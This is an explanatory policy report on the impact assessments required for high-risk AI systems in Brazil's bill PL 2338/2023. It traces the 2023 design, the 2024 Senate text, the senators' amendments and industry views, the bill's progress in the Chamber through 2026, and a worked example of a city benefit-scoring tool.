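# Algorithmic impact assessments in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

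## What an algorithmic impact assessment is, and how the 2023 bill designed it

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a documented analysis of an AI system's risks and benefits for fundamental rights, and of the measures that reduce those risks. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, "bill"), would oblige companies and public bodies responsible for high-risk systems to carry one out before release and keep it up to date afterwards. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the first version, the 2023 bill, in May 2023. The Senate approved a revised text in December 2024. As of 1 October 2026, the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

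### What the assessment is for

In 2018 the AI Now Institute, an American research group, published one of the first proposals for algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), intended for government agencies. Academics soon extended the idea to companies, according to *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023). That report, written for the Brasília research centre LAPIN, describes the AIA as a governance tool that helps those who build or use a system find and reduce its risks to fundamental rights. Brazilian environmental law has used the same technique since 1981, requiring developers to study the likely damage before they build. *Key Themes in AI Regulation* (Bioni, Garrote and Guedes, 2023) distinguishes an impact assessment from an ordinary compliance check because it comes before the decision to go ahead, while the people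 affected can still influence it.

Brazil's social security institute, the INSS, decides many benefit claims automatically, and its handling of urban maternity pay shows the kind of harm an AIA should catch. The application asked whether the applicant had taken leave from work, and the system immediately refused anyone who answered "no". Federal auditors found that applicants could take the question to mean leaving work for good, a mistake that would not happen with a human clerk to help. Refusals on this ground rose from 7,064 in 2021 to 60,379 in 2022, 51,883 of them automatic. Nicolás and Sampaio (2024), who cite these audit figures in *Balancing efficiency and public interest*, add that the INSS had automated its work bit by bit, without proper planning to identify risks.

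Trying out the form on a few dozen applicants would probably have exposed the ambiguity. Appeals are a much less reliable way to find such errors. The INSS automatically refused more than 800,000 claims in 2022, and applicants appealed only about 50,000 of those decisions. Many of the refusals may have been correct, but people who were wrongly refused had to notice the error and appeal.

### How it differs from the data protection report

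Brazil's 2018 data protection law, the LGPD, already provides for an impact assessment, the *relatório de impacto à proteção de dados pessoais* (RIPD). In an RIPD, the controller (the organisation that decides how to use personal data) describes any processing that could endanger civil liberties and fundamental rights, and its safeguards. The data protection agency, the ANPD, can order a controller to produce one. The report must then cover at least the types of data, the methods of collecting and securing them, and the controller's analysis of its own precautions.

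Lemos and colleagues accept that the two instruments share much of their logic, but distinguish them by scope. An RIPD covers how processing personal data may affect the people whose data is processed, while an AIA also covers the algorithm, its programming and its unpredictability, and harms unrelated to personal data. The INSS case would fall under both, since every benefit claim contains personal data. An RIPD would most directly identify bad records. Rest of World's *Brazil's AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025) described a former sugarcane worker whose pension claim failed at once because the system identified her as a man. An AIA is better suited to finding the fault in the maternity question, where the decision would be wrong even if the applicant's answer were recorded perfectly.

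How firmly the LGPD requires an RIPD is debatable. Lemos and colleagues consider it compulsory wherever processing may endanger rights. In April 2023 the ANPD published guidance that, according to the law firm BMA's summary, was non-binding and only recommended a report for high-risk processing. A year later, in a draft guide on high-risk processing, the ANPD (2024) called the report a requirement for such processing.

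The two differ more sharply on publication. The LGPD does not require controllers to publish their reports, as Bioni and colleagues point out. It does let the ANPD ask public bodies to publish theirs, according to gov.br's *Guia para Elaboração de Relatórios de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2026). Even then, gov.br's *Modelo de Relatório de Impacto à Proteção de Dados Pessoais* (2026), a template for federal bodies, seems to include residual risks (those that remain after mitigation) among the contents to withhold, though it allows a general summary. The 2023 bill would have made the level of residual risk public.

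### From the commission of jurists to the bill

In February 2022 the Senate grouped three AI bills for joint consideration, including PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had already passed. Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists to draft a single replacement. He describes its work in the justification attached to *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023). Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the eighteen-member commission, and Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur. The commission heard more than seventy specialists, received 102 written submissions and commissioned a study of AI regulation in more than thirty OECD countries. Its final report and draft law came out on 6 December 2022, and Pacheco introduced the draft as his own bill in May 2023. A temporary Senate committee on AI, the CTIA, later reworked it into the 2024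 text, which has weaker wording on assessments.

PL 21/2020 defined an "artificial intelligence impact report" but did not specify its aims, deadlines or minimum contents. Bioni and colleagues consider the 2023 bill's fuller procedure a clear advance, and argue that a law should set minimum requirements for assessors without limiting what else they do. Bruno Bioni sat on the commission that drafted the bill, so he is partly assessing his own work.

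### The preliminary assessment

In the 2023 bill, a supplier (*fornecedor*) builds an AI system or has it built, and an operator (*operador*) uses it. Later versions use the terms developer and deployer instead. The bill's collective term for them is "AI agents", or AI actors, which does not refer to autonomous software.

Article 13 of Pacheco's bill required developers to carry out a preliminary assessment of every AI system to classify its risk before placing it on the market or using it in a service. Developers of general-purpose systems had to include the purposes they indicated for those systems. If the result was below high risk, the developer had to document the assessment so that the authority could later hold the developer to account.

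The benchmark was a list of fourteen high-risk purposes in Article 17, including credit scoring, recruitment, access to education, medical applications, biometric identification, criminal investigation and border control. The list also covered decisions on eligibility for essential services, expressly including social security, so it would have applied to the INSS system. The authority could add purposes under Article 18 if they met at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, effects on a vulnerable group or harm that is hard to reverse. It first had to consult the sector's regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact.

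Lemos and colleagues see the bill as combining a prescriptive approach, which lists risky uses in advance, with a procedural approach, which identifies risk by examining each system. They warn that a fixed list can miss new uses. The bill's combination only partly addresses this problem, because the detailed examination normally began after the preliminary assessment had classified a system as high-risk.

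Self-classification also gives developers a reason to understate risk. The bill allowed the authority to reclassify a system after giving notice, to order an AIA as part of an investigation, and to penalise a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue preliminary assessment. But companies had to send the authority only those preliminary assessments that found high risk, so a private system rated too low could go unnoticed until something prompted an inquiry. Public bodies had less opportunity to understate risk, because Article 21 required them to publish the preliminary assessments of all their AI systems, whatever the risk level.

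### Who had to carry out the AIA

Once a system was classified as high-risk, Article 22 made the AIA an obligation of the AI actors, which included both developers and deployers. They had to share the preliminary assessment and the AIA with the competent authority. The article did not divide the work between developers and deployers, so it was unclear whether a hospital that bought a diagnostic system needed its own assessment or could rely on the developer's.

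LAPIN's report offers one workable way to divide assessments between developer and deployer. It recommends that the developer assess the system at the design stage and again when development ends, and that the deployer assess it before use if it will run the system on its own data. It also recommends a new assessment after a substantial change to the system or after a year or two, but the bill included none of these recommendations.

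Article 23 required the professional or team conducting the assessment to have the necessary technical, scientific and legal knowledge, and "functional independence", which the bill did not define. An employee could qualify, but the authority was to decide by regulation when someone from outside the developer had to conduct or audit the assessment.

### The four steps and the required contents

Article 24 required assessments to include at least four steps: preparation, understanding the risk, mitigating the risks found, and monitoring. *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, an English translation by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, translates the second step, *cognição do risco*, as "risk cognition". The bill named the steps without describing them. Later proposals have tried to restore the steps to the text.

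Lemos and colleagues expanded the bill's outline into eight steps. Three cover preparation: describing the system in detail, checking that its purpose is lawful, and deciding whether outsiders should take part. One, identifying and evaluating the risks, corresponds to the bill's second step. Three cover mitigation: choosing safeguards, testing whether the result is proportionate to the purpose, and reviewing residual risk, with a supervisory authority consulted beforehand if that risk is still high. The last step, documentation and publication, is meant to match monitoring but does so only loosely, because publishing an assessment lets others watch a system but does not measure how it behaves in use.

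The bill was more exact about contents. The assessment had to consider and record at least:

- the known and foreseeable risks when the system was developed, and others that one could reasonably expect from it;
- the system's benefits;
- the likelihood of adverse consequences, including how many people they might affect;
- the severity of those consequences, including the effort needed to mitigate them;
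- the logic by which the system works;
- the process and results of tests and evaluations, and the mitigation measures taken, to check for effects on rights, with special attention to discrimination;
- training and awareness-raising about the system's risks;
- mitigation measures, with a statement and justification of the residual risk, accompanied by frequent quality-control tests;
- measures to inform the public, and potential users above all, about residual risks, particularly serious dangers to users' health or safety.

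Conventional risk analysis centers on likelihood and severity. For the maternity form, an assessor would have had to estimate how many applicants might misread the question and how hard a wrongful refusal would be to undo. Rest of World reports that applicants wait an average of 278 days for a reply to an INSS appeal.

Including benefits is more contestable. Bioni and colleagues cite a Council of Europe committee on AI, which held that an assessment should detect possible human rights violations and leave any weighing of them against benefits to a later decision. UNESCO's model, however, includes benefits. The 2023 bill required assessors to record benefits but gave no rule for weighing them against risks. Bioni and colleagues also find the bill weak on social rights, such as those concerning work and the environment.

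For systems whose effects might be irreversible or hard to reverse, the assessment also had to take account of early, incomplete or even speculative evidence. A public body had to stop using a system if it could not eliminate or substantially mitigate the risks the AIA identified. The assessment articles did not require companies to stop in that situation, but companies did have to state and justify the residual risk.

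### Updating, consultation and publication

Article 25 required the AIA to continue throughout the system's life, with periodic updates. If an AI actor learned of an unexpected risk to people's rights after the system's release, it had to immediately tell the authority and the people affected.

The consultation rules were, oddly, stricter for updates than for the first assessment. Every update had to include public participation, through at least a simplified consultation of interested parties. For the first assessment, when a design is easiest to change, the bill let the authority decide whether to require the participation of affected groups, depending on the risk and the size of the organisation. Public bodies again faced a stricter rule: before using a high-risk system, they had to hold a public consultation and hearing, with information about the data, the general logic and the test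 results. The INSS would therefore have had to explain its system in public before using it. Whether this would have revealed the maternity question depends on who took part and what they were shown. Bioni and colleagues argue that participation works only if people receive the preliminary documentation and can make their own assessment, which the bill did not guarantee.

The authority would see the whole AIA, while the public would see only its conclusions. Article 26 required at least the following to be published, subject to trade and industrial secrets: the system's purpose, context and scope; the mitigation measures and the remaining level of risk; and a description of how affected groups had taken part, if they had. Article 43 required the authority to create and maintain a public database of high-risk systems, containing the public documents from the assessments. Bioni and colleagues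 expect the database to help developers too, by letting them compare their practice with that of others. The bill did not say who would settle disputes over what counted as a secret, and a broad reading could have left the published conclusions with little detail.

### What was binding and what the authority would decide

The bill made most of the scheme mandatory: the preliminary assessment, the AIA for high-risk systems, qualified and functionally independent assessors, the four steps, the nine items, periodic updates with some consultation, publication of the conclusions, and the database itself. The authority would decide how often updates were due, when to require outside assessors, whether affected groups took part in the first assessment, and what further criteria to add. It would also set the detailed rules for the database and could set different conditions for small companies and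 startups.

The bill left the choice of regulator to the federal executive, so in 2023 nobody knew which body it would be. The regulator would have had to hold public consultations and hearings before issuing its rules, and the law was to take effect one year after publication. Breaches could lead to suspension of a system or a fine of up to 50 million reais per infraction, limited for private companies to 2 per cent of their group's revenue in Brazil. If the regulator had been slow to issue rules, the duty to assess would still have applied, and companies could have faced these penalties without knowing how often to update their assessments.

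## The text the Senate approved in 2024, and its position in the Chamber

The Senate text still requires an AIA for every high-risk system, but it shortens the list of required contents, makes the preliminary assessment optional and leaves many details to sectoral authorities, the federal regulators of fields such as health and banking. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, explained in his *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November 2024 that the idea was to regulate more after the fact and much less in advance.

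That opinion came with a full draft of the bill. Senators changed the draft again before approving it on 10 December, so the November wording of an article is not always final. Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) reproduces the main assessment articles as they reached the Chamber. Bruno Bioni, one of the organisation's directors, helped draft the 2023 bill.

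### The preliminary assessment becomes optional

Under Article 12, an AI actor "may" carry out a preliminary assessment before a system goes on the market or into use. The 2023 bill required developers to do so. Gomes rejected an amendment to delete the preliminary assessment because he thought it was important for classifying risk. But he partly accepted an amendment from Senator Mara Gabrilli, and in doing so changed the assessment from a legal obligation to good practice.

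The text instead gives actors incentives to carry out a preliminary assessment. An authority can count the assessment in an actor's favour when setting a penalty, and the system can receive priority treatment in the conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the required governance measures. The actor can also use the result as evidence that it complies with the law's safety, transparency and ethics requirements.

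The preliminary assessment is voluntary, but a sectoral authority can order an actor to carry one out or to hand over one it has already done. The ANPD, which the Senate text makes the competent authority, can work with the sectoral authorities to reclassify a system and order a full AIA, after giving notice and hearing the actor's defence. The November draft also made the preliminary assessment compulsory for developers of general-purpose and generative AI. Sectoral authorities can simplify or waive the preliminary assessment, though a waiver has little effect when the assessment is voluntary.

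A developer that skips this check must still carry out an AIA if the system or its use is high-risk, and so could break the law without realising it. Article 14 of the November draft lists thirteen high-risk purposes but exempts systems that do not influence a decision or that perform only a narrow procedural task.

Article 16 lets each sectoral authority specify which uses within those purposes count as high-risk, after public participation and a regulatory impact analysis. The ANPD publishes the combined list. The scope of the AIA therefore depends heavily on lists that do not exist yet.

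### Who carries out the AIA, and what it contains

Article 25 places the duty to carry out the assessment on "the developer or the deployer" that puts a high-risk system on the market, taking into account its role in the supply chain. This is more specific than the 2023 bill, but it still does not set out which parts each one should do.

The minimum content is now a single sentence requiring the assessment to record the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how effective those measures are. The 2023 bill's four steps and nine items have been removed, and the November draft has no rules on the assessor's qualifications or independence. The reference to effectiveness is still useful, because a bank that relies on staff to review automated loan refusals should have to show that they catch mistakes, not merely that it has assigned them to the task.

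An actor can ask others in the supply chain for the information it needs, subject to trade and industrial secrecy, but Article 25 does not expressly oblige them to answer. Article 18 of the November draft partly fills this gap by requiring developers to keep records that let deployers meet their own governance obligations, though that duty is also subject to secrecy.

Articles 25 and 26 require actors to carry out the AIA before a system is released, taking the specific context into account, and to continue it throughout the system's life. They must update it periodically, and at least whenever the system changes significantly. If an actor later discovers an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights, it must immediately tell the sectoral authority and the other actors in the chain. It has to notify the people affected only "when necessary", whereas the 2023 bill required this in every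 case.

If an organisation must also prepare a data protection report (RIPD), Article 27 of the November draft allows it to prepare the report and the AIA together. This could save work, since both need a description of the data and the safeguards. The organisation would still have to keep the AIA's conclusions separable, because they are the only part it must publish.

### Which authority makes the rules

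The ANPD coordinates the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), which brings the regulators together. In a legal opinion on the system, the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma (2025) writes that the competent authority also issues general AI rules and acts as the residual regulator, covering activities that have no regulator of their own. Sectoral authorities write specific rules for their fields, receive and analyse AIAs, supervise companies and impose penalties.

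Cria, a permanent council within the SIA, supplies guidelines that the ANPD must use as its starting point for general assessment criteria. Under the November draft, the ANPD also coordinates Cria, so it would help shape the guidelines it has to follow.

The difficulty is that several provisions give the same job to different bodies:

| Matter | ANPD | Sectoral authority |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for the AIA | Sets general criteria and elements (Art. 25 §5) | Regulates the criteria (Art. 25 §6) |
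| How often to update it | Sets the interval (Art. 25 §5) and general parameters (Art. 26) | Regulates the interval (Art. 25 §6) |
| Lighter assessments | Decides with the rest of the SIA when actors may simplify the AIA (Art. 26) | Decides when to make the AIA more flexible (Art. 25 §4) |
| Public participation | Decides when it is necessary (Art. 25 §8) | Decides when it is necessary (Art. 25 §8) |

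The most natural reading is that the ANPD sets a general framework and each sectoral authority fills in the details. Article 48 supports this by making sectoral rules subject to the ANPD's general ones. But Article 16 gives sectoral authorities precedence on technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets, and the November draft defines the SIA as a system without hierarchy among its members. If the ANPD required annual updates and the health regulator considered every three years enough, a hospital could reasonably argue that the interval is a technical matter for the health regulator, while the ANPD could reply that it had set a minimum.

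The bill also leaves open whether the ANPD or the sectoral authorities regulate first. Article 26 requires the ANPD to take account of any existing sectoral rules, which implies that a sectoral authority may regulate first. Data Privacy Brasil wants the ANPD to go first, so that sectoral authorities do not have to rewrite their rules later.

The November draft gave the ANPD its residual powers twice, in Articles 46 and 47. According to a later rapporteur's opinion published by the Federal Senate, Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus each proposed deleting both provisions, which they considered duplicative and an undue concentration of power. The approved text keeps only Article 47.

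An actor can complete and update an AIA without consulting anyone outside unless the authorities decide that a type of case needs outside participation. The 2023 bill required at least a simplified consultation at every update. Gomes wrote that participation would take place "a posteriori", or afterwards, but Article 25 does not specify when.

### What the public sees, and the penalties

The developer of a high-risk system must share its preliminary assessment, if there is one, and its AIA with the sectoral authority. The November version also required the developer to share them with the ANPD, but the approved Article 25 mentions only the sectoral authority. The ANPD can still audit a high-risk system, or order an audit, and must keep the information confidential. It can also accredit outside institutions to examine data for audits and research, again under confidentiality.

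The public gets much less, because Article 28 of the November draft makes public only the AIA's conclusions, subject to trade and industrial secrets and to later regulation. Unlike the 2023 bill, it does not specify what those conclusions must cover, so a company might try to satisfy it with a short statement that it had found the risks acceptable. Article 44 keeps the public database of high-risk systems, which the ANPD would run. According to the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill, the plenary adjusted the wording of that article on the day of the vote.

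Article 50 of the November draft keeps the 2023 bill's two limits on fines, 50 million reais per infraction and 2 per cent of a private group's revenue in Brazil, but does not make clear how the two limits relate. For a group with revenue of 10 billion reais, 2 per cent would be 200 million, four times the fixed limit. Authorities can also issue a warning, publicise the infraction, suspend the system or prohibit the use of particular databases. Public bodies face all of these penalties except the fine. When choosing a penalty, authorities must consider whether the offender has a record of using internal safeguards, including impact assessments.

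### An example: a city buys a scoring tool

Suppose a city buys a tool from a software company to help decide who receives a municipal cash benefit. The tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a caseworker sees the score before deciding.

The tool is high-risk under Article 14, item IV, which covers systems that assess eligibility for public assistance. The city could not easily avoid this classification by citing the caseworker's role, because the score influences the decision. Gomes rejected a similar argument about AI in the courts, noting that human supervisors may trust a system's output too much. The relevant sectoral authority could still define more precisely which scoring tools count as high-risk.

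Either the company or the city may carry out a preliminary assessment. Article 22 of the November draft requires public bodies to publish the preliminary assessments of their high-risk systems, but Article 12 does not require them to make any. If the city has none, it can argue that it has nothing to publish. One could also read the duty to publish as implying a duty to assess, which makes more sense of Article 22 but is hard to reconcile with the word "may" in Article 12.

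Before selling the tool, the company must carry out an AIA. It might find that people without a fixed address receive wrongly low scores because the tool treats missing address records as a sign of an unreliable application. It would weigh this harm against the benefits, such as faster payments. It would then describe a safeguard, perhaps sending every application without an address to a caseworker with the score hidden, and test whether this reduced wrongful refusals.

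The company must send the assessment to the sectoral authority, but it is unclear which body that is. The November draft defines sectoral authorities as federal bodies that regulate particular areas of economic or governmental activity. The ministry responsible for social assistance might qualify if the federal government included it in the official list of SIA members. If it did not, the ANPD would seem the natural substitute, but its residual powers under Article 47 cover "economic activities" without a specific regulator, and a city's welfare programme may not count as an economic activity.

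It is less clear whether the city needs its own AIA. Article 25 applies to a deployer that puts a system on the market, which a city buying software for its own staff does not do in the ordinary sense. But the November draft defines the phrase more broadly, as first making a system available to its users, who could include caseworkers. Article 25 also covers cases where only the *use* is high-risk, and the deployer usually decides the use. However, Article 22 expressly requires an AIA beforehand only for public bodies' biometric identification systems.

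The text is probably better read as requiring the city to assess its own use of the tool. The company may have tested it on applicants elsewhere, with different benefit rules and more complete records. Only the city can find out how often its caseworkers overrule a bad score. It could ask the company for test results, though the company might withhold some on grounds of secrecy. If the city substantially modified the tool, or used it for another purpose such as detecting fraud among existing recipients, the November draft would treat the city as the developer.

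Article 25 does not expressly require the city to send a completed AIA to a regulator, because the duty to share applies to developers. The ANPD can ask a public body at any time for a report on the data its AI system uses and how it processes that data. The 2023 bill would have required the city to consult applicants, but under the Senate text it would have to do so only if the authorities had required participation for this kind of system.

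An applicant could read the published conclusions and any preliminary assessment on the city's website. If refused, the applicant could also ask for an explanation, contest the decision and request human review. None of this guarantees access to the test results, which would show whether the same error affects other people.

If caseworkers notice six months later that people who have moved house several times are getting unusually low scores, and neither assessment predicted this, the city must immediately tell the sectoral authority and the company. Article 25 does not specify who decides whether it is "necessary" to tell the applicants. A significant correction to the tool would require an updated AIA. If the assessment identified a risk that the city could neither eliminate nor substantially reduce, Article 22 would require the city to stop using the tool.

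The company could be fined for breaking these rules, but the city could not. An authority could still suspend the tool, which might protect applicants more than taking money from the budget that pays for their benefits.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill on 17 March 2025 to the Chamber of Deputies, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro is the rapporteur. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote the same week because Ribeiro was still preparing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. An agreement with the Senate would matter because any amendments by the Chamber go back to it.

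By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) described the bill as one of his priorities during the campaign. The bill was still under discussion on 1 October 2026.

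A separate bill, PL 6237/2025, deals with the regulators' powers. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to ensure that they assign the same tasks to the same bodies. The acronym Cria could also cause confusion, because it refers to a council in the Senate text and a committee in PL 6237/2025.

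## Proposals to narrow the duty, and the burden on companies and public bodies

Between June and December 2024, senators proposed to exempt deployers from the duty to assess, change the factors weighed in an AIA, and delete the preliminary assessment. The Senate adopted none of these proposals in full, but it softened the text in response to some of them. The Chamber can still take up the proposals. Industry groups also want a lighter duty, though they give few figures to support their case.

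### Should developers alone carry out the assessment?

Two amendments from June 2024 would have made only "suppliers and/or developers" responsible for the AIA. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed Amendment 22, *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, and a day later Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed Amendment 34, *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, in nearly the same words. Both senators argued that imposing the duty on deployers as well would create too much bureaucracy. They also argued that deployers may lack the technical knowledge to assess a system, and cannot see all the information about its risks because trade secrecy rightly protects it.

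Their justification also suggested, as a fallback, limiting deployers' responsibility to the changes they make when using the technology, but the proposed article did not include this limit.

The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, had partly accepted both amendments by 4 July, according to the Senate's record of Pacheco's bill, which gives no reason. Article 25 still names the deployer but takes account of each actor's role in the supply chain, which may be what he conceded.

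The senators are right that deployers often cannot see how a system works, but developers often do not know how their customers use it. Suppose a supermarket chain buys a tool that ranks job applications. Only the developer knows what data went into it. The developer may not know that the chain rejects everyone who scores below 60 without reading the application, or that it uses the tool to hire night-shift warehouse staff when it was tested on office jobs. These choices affect who gets a job, but the chain can make them without changing the software, so under the fallback it might have nothing to assess.

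Gomes accepted a similar point when he rejected Amendments 175, 181 and 196, under which a deployer would not have taken on a new legal role merely by changing a system's purpose. He replied that a new purpose can alter the level of risk by itself, according to the transcript of the committee's 5 December meeting (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). Under the November draft, a deployer that changed the purpose counted as the developer, so it would have had to carry out an AIA even if Amendments 22 and 34 had passed. De Jesus, who filed Amendment 34, would also have removed that safeguard with Amendment 175.

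Duplication is still a fair complaint, since developer and deployer shouldn't have to run the same tests. Dividing the work, as LAPIN's report suggested, would address this better than exempting one side, but the deployer would then need the developer's results. Article 18 of the November draft requires actors in a supply chain to cooperate and give each other reasonable technical access, but only for the governance duties in that article, and subject to secrecy. The Chamber could extend this requirement to the AIA.

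The European Union takes almost the opposite approach to the two senators, although both noted the bill's similarity to European law. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance must assess the effect of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. According to a March 2026 technical note by CGI.br, Brazil's multisectoral Internet Steering Committee, these deployers must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, how humans will oversee it and what they will do if the risks materialise.

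European developers have separate duties to manage risks and test their systems. In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer, which reduces the duplication that worried Oliveira and de Jesus. Article 27 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

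The three approaches would treat the same deployers differently:

| Would this deployer have to assess? | Amendments 22 and 34 | Senate text | EU Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City office deciding who receives benefits | No | Probably | Yes |
| Private employer ranking job applicants | No | Probably | Usually not |
| Bank scoring borrowers | No | Unclear | Yes |

The Senate text leaves unclear whether a company that buys an AI system must assess it, partly because a buyer may not count as putting a system on the market. The duty is also unclear for banks because the Senate's high-risk list does not mention credit scoring. If the Chamber resolved both doubts by requiring an assessment, Brazil's duty would cover more private deployers than Article 27 of the EU AI Act does.

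### Counting benefits as well as harms

Senator Esperidião Amin, in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, objected that the definition of an AIA covered only a system's negative effects. His Amendment 209 would have required assessors to weigh effects on fundamental rights together with innovation, socio-economic benefits and public policy.

The objection was out of date when the Senate received it on 5 December. Amin had dated his text 1 July, and by November Gomes's draft defined an AIA as including measures to increase a system's positive effects. Article 25 of that draft also required assessors to record benefits to fundamental rights. Amin's amendment would have added a wider range of benefits. A company could have weighed faster growth or lower costs against the harm to people it wrongly refused, even if those people gained nothing from the savings. The amendment included no rule for balancing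 such benefits against harms.

Amin also wanted to count people as "affected" only if they suffered serious harm as a direct result of a system. Under his definition, a person who was denied a job might have had to prove serious harm before using the bill's right to an explanation.

On 9 December Amin asked to withdraw Amendment 209 and thirteen others. Gomes recommended rejecting all the amendments still before the full Senate, including several later ones from Amin.

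### Making the risk check optional

Amendment 135, also from de Jesus, would have deleted the preliminary assessment. Gomes rejected it but made the assessment optional. In December he cited that change as a reason to reject four more amendments on the two kinds of assessment, saying he had already relaxed the rules considerably to encourage economic freedom. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he also partly accepted ten amendments in order to remove "excessive" requirements for AIAs, but he didn't list them.

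CGI.br argues that making the check optional contradicts the bill's logic, because risk-based regulation relies on companies to help identify and manage risk. The check is the first step, in which companies find out whether their system is banned, high-risk or largely unregulated. CGI.br would change "may" to "must" in Article 12. Under its proposal, regulators could simplify the check, especially for smaller firms and low-impact systems, but could no longer waive it.

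The extra burden should be small for most companies. CGI.br has in mind a simple check of what a system does against the legal lists of banned and high-risk uses, perhaps on a form supplied by the regulator. A careful company has to make that check anyway to find out whether it needs an AIA, so the new work would mostly be writing down the result.

A duty covering every AI system would still create a lot of paperwork for spam filters and similar tools. The EU has a narrower rule, which CGI.br also cites. If a developer believes its system is not high-risk even though it falls within a listed high-risk area, the developer must document the reasons before release and register the system. Brazil could adopt this rule if the Chamber thought CGI.br's proposal too broad. It would cover the doubtful cases, where a company has the most to gain from classifying its system's risk too low.

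Oliveira and de Jesus's amendments required an AIA only when the preliminary assessment found high risk. That made sense in June 2024, when the preliminary assessment was compulsory. The later text made it optional, so combining the two would have let a developer avoid the AIA by skipping the preliminary assessment.

### Shortening the high-risk list

The committee also narrowed the duty by changing which systems count as high-risk. The November draft included large-scale systems that recommend and distribute online content to maximise the time people spend on a service. In December Gomes took them off the list in response to Amendments 153, 165 and 183, calling the provision too generic and citing freedom of expression. Companies would therefore not need an AIA for these systems. CGI.br objects to the related Article 77, which leaves systems affecting freedom of expression, such as content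 moderation, to separate legislation. It wants to delete the article so that regulators can consider those systems.

Gomes had already removed large-scale use from the criteria that regulators apply when they add new high-risk purposes, reasoning that most AI systems train on large amounts of data and the criterion could catch too many of them. But the criterion concerned how widely an organisation implements a system, not how much data the system trains on. A model trained on millions of records might serve only one small clinic.

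The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate's version does not. CGI.br wants to restore it, pointing out that credit bureaus score the whole population and that their generalisations can discriminate against poorer groups. A regulator might still decide that the item on essential private services covers some lending. Naming credit scoring in the law would save banks and borrowers from having to argue over whether it does.

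### What industry says about cost and legal uncertainty

The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) seems to have become less opposed to the bill as the Senate softened it. The news outlet Brasil de Fato attributed the failure of an earlier committee vote to lobbying by technology companies and CNI, and to opposition from the right. Shortly before the December vote, it still listed CNI, Google and Meta among those resisting the bill. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), issued on 3 December, supported Gomes's November text and called the industry's manoeuvres extremely worrying. Two days later, Gomes thanked CNI for indicating its agreement with the text. He had an interest in showing broad support, so his remark is only limited evidence of what CNI thought about AIAs.

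The Minas Gerais industry federation, FIEMG, criticizes parts of the approved text but does not reject regulation. The civil liability chapter of its guide for companies, *Privacidade em Pauta*, warns of "much legal uncertainty" and argues that the terms "high risk" and "excessive risk" come from foreign models and fit poorly with Brazilian liability law. This objection concerns who pays for damage, so it would remain even if Congress dropped the AIA. The governance chapter calls the technical and legal requirements challenging but accepts that regulation is necessary.

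The guide wrongly tells companies that the preliminary assessment is compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 12 makes it optional unless an authority asks for it. The mistake illustrates the uncertainty the guide describes, and it is understandable, since a company can hardly know that its system is high-risk without some kind of check. A clear duty would be easier to explain to FIEMG's members than the present rule.

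CIPL is a data policy think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, funded by the firm and more than 85 member companies. In January 2024 it commented on the 2023 bill, supporting assessments that cover both risks and benefits but warning that treating all actors alike would hurt smaller entities, open-source developers and innovators. It also wanted the law not to duplicate the LGPD. The Senate text partly addresses both concerns by distinguishing actors' roles and letting a company prepare its AIA together with its data protection report.

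CIPL's other main concern was confidentiality. It wanted safeguards on access to the database of high-risk systems, because fraudsters could use details of a fraud-detection tool to evade it. It also suggested that a company should keep its legal privilege over the contents of an AIA after sending it to the regulator. Senator Mara Gabrilli proposed a similar limit for health in Amendment 146, which would have let the health regulator decide whether to publish assessment documents widely or show them only to health professionals and services. Gomes accepted the amendment in part but did not adopt this proposal.

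These claims about cost are not backed by figures. Oliveira and de Jesus did not estimate how much time or money a second assessment would take. FIEMG notes that human review of every automated decision could be expensive, but gives no figure, and human review is a separate duty from the AIA. CIPL does not quantify its warning about smaller entities either. That warning is plausible, because a firm with one product must learn the method just as a large competitor does, with less revenue to pay for it. A useful estimate would separate the initial expense of learning the method from the cost of each update, and subtract the work a company already does for its data protection report.

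### Lighter rules for small firms

The Senate text partly addresses the concern about small firms, and CGI.br lists several provisions that would ease their obligations. Article 7 provides for special deadlines and simpler procedures for giving explanations, depending on the organisation's size. Article 67 calls for different criteria for systems from small companies and start-ups that help develop the national technology industry. Under Article 73, regulators must create simplified regimes for some research and public-interest projects. The SIA can also simplify the AIA itself for particular types of actor.

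When regulators classify a new use as high-risk, Article 16 of the November draft requires them to consider the practical difficulties companies face and provide a transition period. They must not impose abnormal or excessive burdens.

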